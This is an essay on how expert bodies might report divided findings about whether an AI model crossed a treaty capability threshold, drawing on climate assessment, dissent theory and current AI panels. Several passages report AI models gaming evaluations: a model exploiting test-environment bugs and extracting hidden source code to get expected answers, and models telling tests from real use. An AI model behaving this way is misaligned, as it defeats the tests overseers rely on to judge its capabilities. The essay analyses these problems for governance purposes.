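# Reporting divided expert conclusions on AI capabilities to treaty decision-makers

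## What is a split verdict on an AI capability, and who has to act on it?

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to tell when a model counts as dangerous. The agreement could set a capability threshold, an agreed level of ability that triggers duties when a model reaches it. A group of specialists, the expert body, examines the model and gives a written answer, the finding, on whether it has crossed the threshold. When members of the body disagree, or several bodies reach different conclusions about the same model, the finding is a split verdict. The governments that receive it still have to decide what to do.

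The evidence starts with tests, in which evaluators set a model tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program or solving a problem in virology, and record what it does. The scores seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a threshold concerns what the model could do in the world and tests take place under artificial conditions. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The expert body therefore has to use judgement as well as scores, and its members can reach different conclusions.

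The experts' work ends with the finding. Governments then decide whether to demand new safeguards, halt a training run, send inspectors or do nothing, and each choice has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its society open to serious harm. A state's choice depends on its action cut-off, the lowest probability of a crossing at which it judges acting better than waiting. Two states could fully accept the same finding and still act differently, for instance because one of them hosts the company that would have to stop work.

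AI companies already run a private version of this process. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with Critical above High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged the models against them and chose the safeguards. A treaty would give those jobs to different people, so the finding has to include enough information for governments that took no part in the testing.

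### No treaty body makes such findings yet

As of the end of November 2026, no treaty in force is known to have a body that rules on whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports that it had 21 signatures by its second anniversary. Its one ratification came from the European Union in May 2026, and it needs five to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists no date of entry into force for any signatory. Even in force, the convention would address how AI use fits with rights and democratic institutions, not what a single model can do.

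Two international groups of experts report to governments on AI. The UN General Assembly created the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel writes an annual report and shorter thematic briefs, and covers only non-military matters. The United Nations states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. In its second brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised countries on how to build AI capacity without training the largest models themselves. The second group produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which synthesises research and makes no policy recommendations. Its advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations. Either group could supply people and working practices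 to a future treaty body, but neither has the job of giving a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" on a named model.

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. That would help an expert body a good deal, since results from different laboratories are currently hard to compare, but the declaration does not set up such a body. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that neither the United States nor China had signed and that nobody had explained how enforcement would work.

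Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that the meeting did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. He also called for independent and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's own news service on allAfrica, described his appeal more modestly as a call to begin discussions.

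The two leading AI powers have committed to less in writing. A US official said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of the agreement, and quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Agreed thresholds are at the same early stage. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a proposed first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. An expert body applying this threshold would have to assess the developers as well as the model. The company also suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure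 of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

Part of this subject therefore concerns the future. Most of what we know about reporting expert disagreement to governments comes from climate assessment, courts, arms control, trade law and intelligence, and any lesson applied from those fields to AI is an inference.

### Where experts part ways

A government can learn very little from a vote of seven to four, because the same count can come from members who disagree about what happened in a test, what the result implies, what the threshold's words mean, or how sure one must be before writing "crossed". Each kind of disagreement needs different treatment in the report.

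When evaluators disagree about the facts, more evidence may well end the split. For example, two evaluators watch a model complete a hacking task, and one believes it found the flaw by itself while the other believes it had seen the solution in training. A useful report on their disagreement would include the records of the runs, the test conditions and, above all, which further test would settle the point. A state can then pay for that test or demand the access to the model that it requires.

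Members may instead accept every result but disagree about what it implies. For example, they may all agree that a model beats most specialists on written virology questions, but disagree on whether it could therefore help a novice make a pathogen. Running the same exam again would not bring them closer to agreement. States need to see the assumptions that connect the score to each conclusion, such as that the hard part of making a pathogen is knowledge, or that it is laboratory skill. Once an assumption is written down, a government's own scientists can examine it and look for a different kind of study that bears on it.

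Experts may also split because they read a threshold's wording differently. If the threshold is "can carry out a cyberattack without human help", one member might count an attack for which a person chose the target, while another might not. Governments have already created a dispute of this kind over the word "superintelligence". Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, observes that a US executive order of 29 September 2026 gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, uses the word for AI that is smarter than humans across the board. Every chatbot qualifies under the order's definition, so, as Bello argues, the word can no longer mark the point at which closer checks begin. An expert body faced with an ambiguous threshold should give its answer under each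 reading and ask the parties to choose between them, because the parties wrote the text and technical skill gives the experts no special authority over what the parties meant.

The remaining kind of split is over how much proof is enough, though it is easy to mistake for a scientific disagreement. Suppose two members both put the chance that a model can copy itself to outside computers at 70%, but one writes "crossed" and the other writes "not shown". They agree about the model but apply different standards of proof. The right standard depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger, which is for governments to judge. Bengio and colleagues report a similar case from 2025, in which several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that required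 positive proof of such help could have concluded from the same tests that it had no reason to act.

For a split of this kind, the report should state the probability separately from the verdict. It also helps to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or an event occurs. Confidence is a judgement, not a probability, of how well evidence and expert agreement support a statement. A body might put the likelihood of a crossing at 50% after years of careful tests, or because it has almost no evidence. A government would have much more reason to commission further testing in the second case.

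### One model, three readings

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how these disagreements can overlap. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family that OpenAI's system card covers. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced to express AI ability in human terms.

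To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that gives the model's probability of success P(t) on a task that takes a human t hours. The 50% time horizon is the length h at which P(h) = 0.5, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time a model can work unattended, because it measures difficulty and the systems usually finish several times faster than people do. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a version with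 228 tasks, up from 170 before a revision that METR (2026) announced in January.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could count such attempts as failures (its standard method), leave them out, or count them as successes, and the result varied enormously depending on the choice. The last column of the table compares each result with a 24-hour threshold, invented here for illustration.

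| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | not crossed |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | crossed |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given | crossed |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the longest of these at nearly seven full-time working weeks. One organisation produced all three readings, so this was not a split verdict. But if three experts on a treaty body each preferred a different row, they would vote two to one for "crossed" on the same set of runs.

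Their disagreement would be partly about definitions. An expert who counts the cheating as success can argue that the threshold concerns what a model can get done, and that someone using it for harm would not mind broken rules. A colleague can answer that copying a hidden answer is not evidence that the model can do a day's engineering. They could also disagree about the facts, because human reviewers have to decide which suspicious runs were cheating, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

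Twenty-four hours also lies inside both of the intervals METR gave, so an expert who accepts the standard method still could not rule out that the line was crossed, and an expert who prefers to leave the cheating out could not rule out that it wasn't. The vote would then depend on how much certainty the word "crossed" requires. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a treaty that set its line at 24 hours would require a finding that those tasks cannot reliably support.

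METR called none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend in AI progress. From these it believed that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the best already available. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on different evidence from the time horizon, some of it supplied by the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, and it cautions that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight. A government would want to see the verdict together with the three readings, the reason for setting them aside, and the terms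 on which METR evaluated the model.

Expert bodies in other fields have developed three main formats for reporting disagreement and doubt to decision-makers. Calibrated language, which the UN's climate panel uses, gives words for uncertainty fixed meanings in advance, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A minority view is a conclusion or line of reasoning that some members hold against the majority, and the body publishes it with the finding. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting probabilities or ranges from experts and recording their reasons. It is sometimes followed by pooling, which combines the experts' probabilities into one using a stated formula.

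## Why report disagreement instead of one agreed finding?

Calibrated words, minority views and elicited probabilities show governments that their experts have doubts or disagree. An expert body could instead negotiate until every member accepts one text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, largely works this way, and its 2007 report set off a long argument about what an agreed text can hide.

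### How the 2007 sea-level range came to look so certain

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* included a table of how far the sea might rise by the 2090s under six emissions scenarios, with figures from 18 to 59 cm. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the estimate for the warmest scenario, which sets the top of the range. Seawater expands as it warms, which would add 28 cm, and melting glaciers would add 12 cm. Extra snow on Antarctica would outweigh melting on Greenland and lower the total by 3 cm. Ice sliding into the sea from those two ice sheets would add 3 cm, for a total of 40 cm.

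The weak point was the sliding ice, because glaciers around the edges of both ice sheets had recently sped up and no model could properly reproduce the process. The IPCC assumed that the ice flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would stay the same for the rest of the century, so the range left out any further acceleration. It disclosed in the table's heading that the figures excluded rapid changes in ice flow. In the text, it explained that faster flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, that it could not rule out a larger increase, and that there was "no consensus" on the size of the effect.

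Many journalists compared only the upper ends of the two reports' projections for sea-level rise. That figure was 88 cm in the 2001 report and 59 cm in the new one, which looked like good news. A RealClimate author who had attended the IPCC's Paris meeting in the German delegation showed that the two figures covered different things.

| Step from the 2001 figure to the 2007 figure | Change | Upper limit |
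|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in the 2001 report | | 88 cm |
| Leave out the allowance for uncertainty about land ice | −18 cm | 70 cm |
| Stop at about 2095 instead of 2100 | −5 cm | 65 cm |
| Use a 90% interval instead of a 95% interval | −3 cm | 62 cm |
| Remaining differences | −3 cm | 59 cm |

Changes in what the number covered therefore account for about 26 of the 29 cm. Scientists had become less sure about the ice since 2001, so the authors discussed it in the text instead of including it in the range, and the range became narrower.

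Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, whose numbers then stick in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities are overlooked. In the extract that Grist published, they note that West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, and that the IPCC could have asked experts for their individual estimates. They also compare the case with ozone. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out chemical reactions most researchers had dismissed, and assessments generally played down this omission until the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985.

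It is less clear that the search for consensus caused the omission. The IPCC said it left out a number because the published research offered no basis for one. Oppenheimer and colleagues only presume that a lack of consensus explains why the summary also omits West Antarctica's longer-term contribution. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) suspected that professional caution played a part, since researchers who played down the dangers seemed to him more successful at winning funding. If he was right, experts asked separately might have given equally cautious numbers.

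Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had helped write the 2007 assessment, called the criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people quote the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around them. The press coverage supports this. The German delegation had proposed removing the sliding ice from the table so that readers would know what the figures covered, but no other delegation supported the proposal. One reason the assessment's authors gave against it was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

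RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments that concluded the sea might rise by more than a metre by 2100. These assessments do not prove the IPCC's table wrong, because the IPCC had never called 59 cm the worst case. But a coastal planner who relied on the table alone would have missed a possibility that many specialists took seriously three years later.

An AI expert body could make the same mistake. Suppose its members agree on what a model did in tests but not on how much more it could do with better tools. If the headline gives only the test result, governments may assume that better tools would add nothing. The inference from climate to AI is fairly safe because it depends only on busy readers looking at the headline first.

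### Two arguments against requiring agreement

In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher who has served on British advisory committees, argues more broadly that expert advice should be plural and conditional, meaning that experts should set out each reasonable interpretation together with the assumptions behind it. He uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot, and argues that experts often present uncertainty as risk. He adds that experts disagree about which question to ask. "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than what we have now?" can have different answers on the same data, and Stirling cites work on rational choice showing that analysis need not lead to a single answer in such cases. He also argues that a single definitive account is the easiest kind to manipulate politically,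 because it hides the alternatives.

His best evidence concerns the costs that different energy technologies impose on health and the environment. Many of the 63 studies he reviewed gave narrow ranges of uncertainty or none. Results across the studies differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister would have had to compare the studies to see that a precise answer in one of them depended on its assumptions.

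That shows how misleading one confident study can be, but not that governments decide better when they receive several interpretations. For the latter claim, Stirling relies on a handful of cases. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons, and still sets one rate. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked policies on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that such a map would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed it. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, though it suggests that officials can misjudge how much complexity their superiors will accept.

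Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a group of scientists is entitled to be believed because of the quality of its deliberation, which improves when the majority has to answer a minority it cannot dismiss. They add that demanding unanimity makes deliberation worse, because members who want to protect the group's authority will claim to agree when they do not. In passages reposted by Gibson (2015) in *Scientists speaking with one voice*, they also argue that a unanimity rule unfairly favours the status quo. If a capability threshold is treated as "not crossed" by default and everyone must consent to a finding of "crossed", a single member can prevent the treaty's duties from ever starting.

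The philosophers still see a place for agreement, and they propose reaching it through "deliberative acceptance". The group tests its conclusion against a serious alternative, the minority feels that the others heard it as an equal, and the minority then lets the conclusion stand as the group's own. A treaty body could copy most of this, but the last step requires good faith from the minority. A member under instructions from a government might never consent, however fair the discussion.

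Both arguments assume that competent people can disagree about the same evidence. *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme's chapter on the IPCC's methods, cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. Experts can therefore disagree even if none of them was careless. A unanimous verdict may also mean only that nobody wanted to object. Beatty (2018), in *Consensus*, says the IPCC uses "consensus" to mean that no one openly objects, which leaves readers guessing how far the members really agree.

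### What a single voice offers

Governments still have good reasons to want one answer. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, that consensus gives policymakers a stable foundation. They warn that without it, governments may keep scrapping and rewriting their AI policies. They credit the IPCC's agreed assessments with making the negotiations for the UN climate convention possible. An AI treaty would need this stability too. A government that orders a company to stop training a model may have to defend the order in court or in parliament, which is easier when one clear finding supports it.

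The brief also describes a case that limits the argument, in which agreement among experts did not persuade governments that disliked their conclusions. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final report. The brief attributes the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

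A single text also gives opponents no dissenting paragraph to quote. Haixin Dang's *Minority Reports* (2023), a philosophical defence of publishing dissent, concedes that even modest scientific disagreement can reduce public support for environmental policy. Hulme explains that the IPCC is especially exposed because a critic needs only one dissenter to attack a body that bases its authority on its members' agreement. Dissent would do less damage to a body that never promised unanimity. A single text can also still be quoted selectively, as when journalists quoted the 59 cm figure without the warnings printed beside it.

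A joint, unsigned finding may also protect the experts, because a government that dislikes it cannot easily tell whom to punish. Stirling faced this danger as a member of a 2003 British scientific review of genetically modified crops. The review openly reported its members' differing views, and its minutes record covert attempts to damage his career. This openness may have made him a target, although it also put the attempts on record.

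Velasco and colleagues favour protecting members in another way, by separating assessment from regulation. The UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, evaluates the evidence on radiation and leaves safety standards to other organisations. Its members have less to fear from governments because they do not make the rules. An AI expert body that assessed evidence without setting rules would have the same protection even if it published its disagreements, so the need to protect members is only a partial argument for reporting one agreed finding.

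### When dissent is a tactic

The most serious objection to publishing disagreement is that experts might write dissents they don't believe. Suppose a treaty lets states nominate experts, and the expert body examines a model whose developer is based in one of those states. A finding of "crossed" would force the company to stop work. That state's nominee can write that the evidence is insufficient with little risk, because AI tests always leave gaps, a request for more proof sounds like ordinary scientific caution, and nobody can show what the expert privately thinks. Even if the expert loses the vote, any government that would rather wait can cite the dissent as an official document. An expert from a rival state may instead be tempted to write "crossed" too readily, to slow a competitor down.

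Dang discusses a similar problem, in which special interests use minority reports to cast doubt and delay action. Dang's example is industry-funded research on hazards such as tobacco smoke, so applying the argument to states is an inference. If anything, the danger looks greater with states, because they would choose members of the body directly.

Requiring unanimity would make things worse. The same expert could then block a finding of "crossed", and other governments would see only a weaker text, with no sign of who had insisted on it. Deciding by majority and keeping all dissents secret would deny the expert a platform, but it would also silence honest members who had noticed something important.

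How much should a government change its mind when it reads a dissent? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the answer depend on how often the member would dissent in each case. Take a government that puts the chance of a crossing at 70%, and an honest expert who would dissent 20% of the time if the model had crossed the threshold and 80% of the time if it had not (all these numbers are invented). After reading the dissent, the government should lower its estimate to

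0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

Now suppose the expert is protecting a company at home and would dissent 90% of the time if the model had crossed the threshold and 95% of the time if it had not. The same calculation gives 69%, so the dissent should barely matter. But the government does not know which kind of expert it is dealing with. If it guesses wrong, it may be swayed by a dissent meant to protect a company, or ignore an honest warning because of the expert's nationality.

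Expert bodies can make the tactic harder, most usefully by requiring every dissenter to give reasons and evidence and to name the further test that would settle the point. Other scientists could then check the argument, whatever the dissenter's motives. This would expose a lazy dissent, but a clever one could survive, because real gaps in the evidence are easy to find. The dissenter's home state might also control access to the model and refuse the test its nominee had asked for. The rule therefore works much better if the treaty gives the expert body a right to run that test.

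Members can also declare their interests, including who nominated them, who employs them and who funds their research. This would matter in AI, where much of the expertise is in companies. Four of the forty experts on the UN's new AI panel hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Readers can use a declaration to discount a dissent, but they cannot tell from it how much to discount, since an expert with a conflict of interest may still be right.

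The report can state how many members support each position, so that one objector among fifteen does not look like half the field. Dang would also have members sign their positions. But when states nominate the members, signatures let a government check whether its expert followed instructions, a drawback Dang does not consider. A secret vote would make those instructions harder to enforce, but readers could no longer connect a dissent with the dissenter's interests.

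Dang is not worried that experts would file too many dissents. The US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and allowed minority reports, but only three appeared alongside more than 160 consensus reports. This suggests that scientists in general rarely file dissents, but it is much weaker evidence about a treaty body, because those panels did not have to decide whether a member's home state must shut down a valuable project.

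All of these safeguards weaken when several states coordinate, and the count of supporters fails completely. Three honest experts of the kind described above, working independently, should lower the government's 70% to about 4%. If three experts repeat one argument that their governments agreed on in advance, the second and third add nothing, but the report would still list three dissenters, and that number would make the tactic more effective.

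Declarations of interest fail almost as badly. A state with no AI industry could support the developer's home state in return for a trade deal or a vote elsewhere, and its expert could truthfully leave the form blank. The expert might not know about the bargain. Signatures would help the states check that everyone had kept to it.

Requiring dissenters to give reasons is the best safeguard against coordinated dissent, though an imperfect one. Allied governments could pay for studies and draft a more polished dissent than one expert could write alone. But more signatures do not make a weak argument stronger, and other scientists can still test it. An expert body that feared coordination could group the dissents by argument, so that five members with the same objection appeared as one objection with five supporters. It could then ask reviewers from states outside the dispute to assess each objection,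 provided the treaty let those reviewers see the test records.

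## How do international AI panels and evaluators report disagreement now?

The *International AI Safety Report* series, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, began with a written rule for dissent. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure. The countries at the summit and the United Nations each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not write them. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, works with the secretariat to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, he decides what the text will say. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have a differing view noted in a footnote or appendix.

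Under this rule, a nominee who wants to protect a company at home can object to a conclusion but cannot keep it out. The drawback is heavy reliance on the Chair, who also picks the writers. A dissenter need not give evidence or name a test that would settle the point. The rule covers only members of the advisory panel, so a writer or senior adviser whom the Chair overrules has no equivalent right, although the writers work more closely with the research than the panel does.

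### Two notes from one country

The first results of this rule appeared that May in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in a section headed "Differing views". The advisory panel had 32 members, nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The section contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. In the first, he objected that the tone was too negative and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked future editions to cover AI's effects on education, information and democracy, the range of possible regulation, and the assessment of human rights before developers deploy a system. He called the lack of material on rights a significant omission. He did not dispute any statement about what an AI system can do in either note.

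In the conclusion, however, the 75 contributors write, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they list capabilities among the subjects. A government could learn from this that the contributors disagreed about capabilities, but not what exactly they disagreed about or how many took each side.

Nobody put a dispute about capabilities on record. The writers had no right to do so, and panel members may have accepted compromise wording. The format, which prints each dissenter's name beside a country, may also have discouraged objections. Several nominees worked for governments, including one at the US Department of Commerce and one at France's General Directorate of Enterprises, and a dissenting note from either could have looked like a diplomatic statement. These explanations are guesses, but if members had reasons to avoid objecting, a nearly empty appendix is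 weak evidence that they agreed.

The interim report is rather better at presenting disagreement among researchers in general. Its chapter on the coming years divides the dispute about future progress into three questions: whether developers will keep scaling up resources quickly, whether doing so would bring rapid advances, and whether better algorithms would. This separates people who expect slow progress because money will run short from those who expect it because larger models will stop improving. The report is less helpful on degrees of doubt. Its glossary defines an AI risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no fixed meaning to any word for probability. Bengio wrote that he wanted the next version to be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were.

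### How the 2026 edition changed the process

The dispute rule applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the government planned to review it before any further ones. In the 2026 edition, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the team took up reviewers' comments where it thought this appropriate. In describing this process, they mention no option to have a dissent noted, and the table of contents lists no section for differing views.

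The reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Consulting them makes sense because they hold much of the evidence. But if a company contested a statement about its own model, the published process would not show readers that it had done so or how the writers had answered.

Seoighe asked for more on human rights, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves rights, fairness and privacy largely to other assessments, such as the UN panel's. Governments that care about those subjects can at least see from his note that a panel member raised them.

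The 2026 writers use words such as "likely" and "plausible" but do not define them where they explain the report's scope and process. They say AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A government planning for 2030 needs to know which of the three is most probable, and calling them all plausible does not rank them. To make the range of outcomes more specific, the writers added scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction.

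The report's wording on biological weapons, that tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, is just as hard to interpret. It would be true whether the evaluators put the chance of such help at 2% or 60%, and whether or not they agreed with each other. The extra safeguards show that the companies thought the possibility serious enough to act on, but readers cannot tell how serious anyone thought it was.

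### The UN panel's broad agreement

In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. They presumably meant "unanimous" rather than "unilateral", since they add that the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point.

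This disclaimer is an honest general warning, but it does not help anyone judge a particular finding. It covers both uncontroversial statements about how language models work and the much more contested statement that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents. Either statement could have the support of 39 members or of 25. Officials also gave the warning less prominence when they presented the report. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the realities the report documents as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

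The body of the report does set out some conflicting evidence, most clearly on the economy. The panel cites research that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, and offers no other explanation. Institutions may explain the difference, but the US figure covers a narrow age group and the panel mentions no age limit for the Danish data, so part of the gap may come from which workers the researchers counted.

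It also compares forecasts of AI's economic effect. Several use total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

| Forecast | What it measures | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative estimates | AI's contribution to total factor productivity | 10 years | under 1% |
| Intermediate estimates | Gain in gross domestic product | 10 years | 5% to 7% |
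| One scenario of full automation | Output | none given | about tenfold |
| Survey of economists, AI researchers and others, median | US total factor productivity | each year, to 2030 | about 1.2% |
| Same survey, assuming rapid AI progress | US total factor productivity | each year, to 2030 | 1.9% to 2.0% |

The panel says the forecasts span an order of magnitude, but a reader cannot compare the rows directly. The survey's 1.2% is a yearly rate, so although it looks close to the conservative estimate, over ten years it would add up to about 13%, more than the intermediate estimate. The panel is also unclear about what the 1.2% covers. In the main text, the panel describes it as AI's contribution to productivity, but in a footnote as productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. A policymaker could easily mistake some of these differences for disagreement between experts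 when the experts were answering different questions.

According to the same footnote, the vast majority of the disagreement in the survey lay within scenarios rather than between them. Experts who assumed the same pace of AI progress still gave very different economic forecasts, so they were mainly divided over how labour markets would absorb AI.

An AI expert body could use the same method to find out what a split verdict is about. It would ask each member for the probability of a crossing under each reading of the threshold, then divide the spread of the answers into two parts:

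total variance = average variance within each reading + variance of the readings' averages.

In the earlier example of a threshold for cyberattacks "without human help", suppose that three members answer twice, first assuming that a person may choose the target and then assuming that nobody may. The numbers are invented.

| | Person may choose the target | Nobody may choose the target | Average of all answers | Share of variance between readings |
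|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 80%, 85%, 90% | 20%, 25%, 30% | 55% | 98% |
| Body B | 30%, 60%, 90% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 55% | 4% |

A headline probability of 55% would make the two bodies look the same. The members of Body A nearly agree once the threshold is defined, and the treaty's parties can define it. The members of Body B disagree about the model itself, so they need better evidence, and clarifying the wording would hardly help.

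### What the members argued about

The UN panel qualifies its claims about safety much less. In its chapter on AI agents, it states that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency, and it mentions no researchers who doubt this. Yet some of its members seem to have had reservations about the subject. In May, the Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, published a message that it attributed to Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. According to the message, most members worried much more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and there was "pushback" against more hypothetical dangers. The message predicted that the panel would mention AI deception but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

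Two months later the panel's report discussed both but did not mention the argument. If the message is genuine, the members must have changed their minds, compromised or stopped arguing before publication. A government would want to know which, since a finding that survived strong objections deserves more trust than one that opponents stopped fighting.

A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel on this point in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They work at Umeå University, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions will naturally disagree, and that the panel presented a "smoothed" consensus although its mandate was to document disagreements. They also question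 the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they observe matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members.

The charge of smoothing over disagreement is too broad for the economic chapter, where conflicting results are easy to find, but it is stronger on safety. The complaint about emphasis is also hard to reconcile with Bengio's reported message that the majority wanted more on present harms. Outsiders cannot tell whether a few members steered the report towards catastrophic risk or whether the others came to agree with them. This uncertainty supports the critics' main request, which is that the panel publish how it chooses priorities, what it counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also want it to present competing views with the basis for each, and to use calibrated language for the strength of the evidence.

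### Who should write the rules?

The lack of published rules goes back to the panel's creation. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its biodiversity equivalent each leave such rules to a plenary of all member states. In March 2026, Guterres told the new panel that within a few months it would establish its working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). With so little time, the members may well have put the assessment first.

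Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Freedom to write its own rules could protect the UN panel from similar control. Tucker and colleagues asked whether the panel's work faced such filtering. A September press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work, which answers part of their question. The release gives no rule for settling differences between members or recording a minority view.

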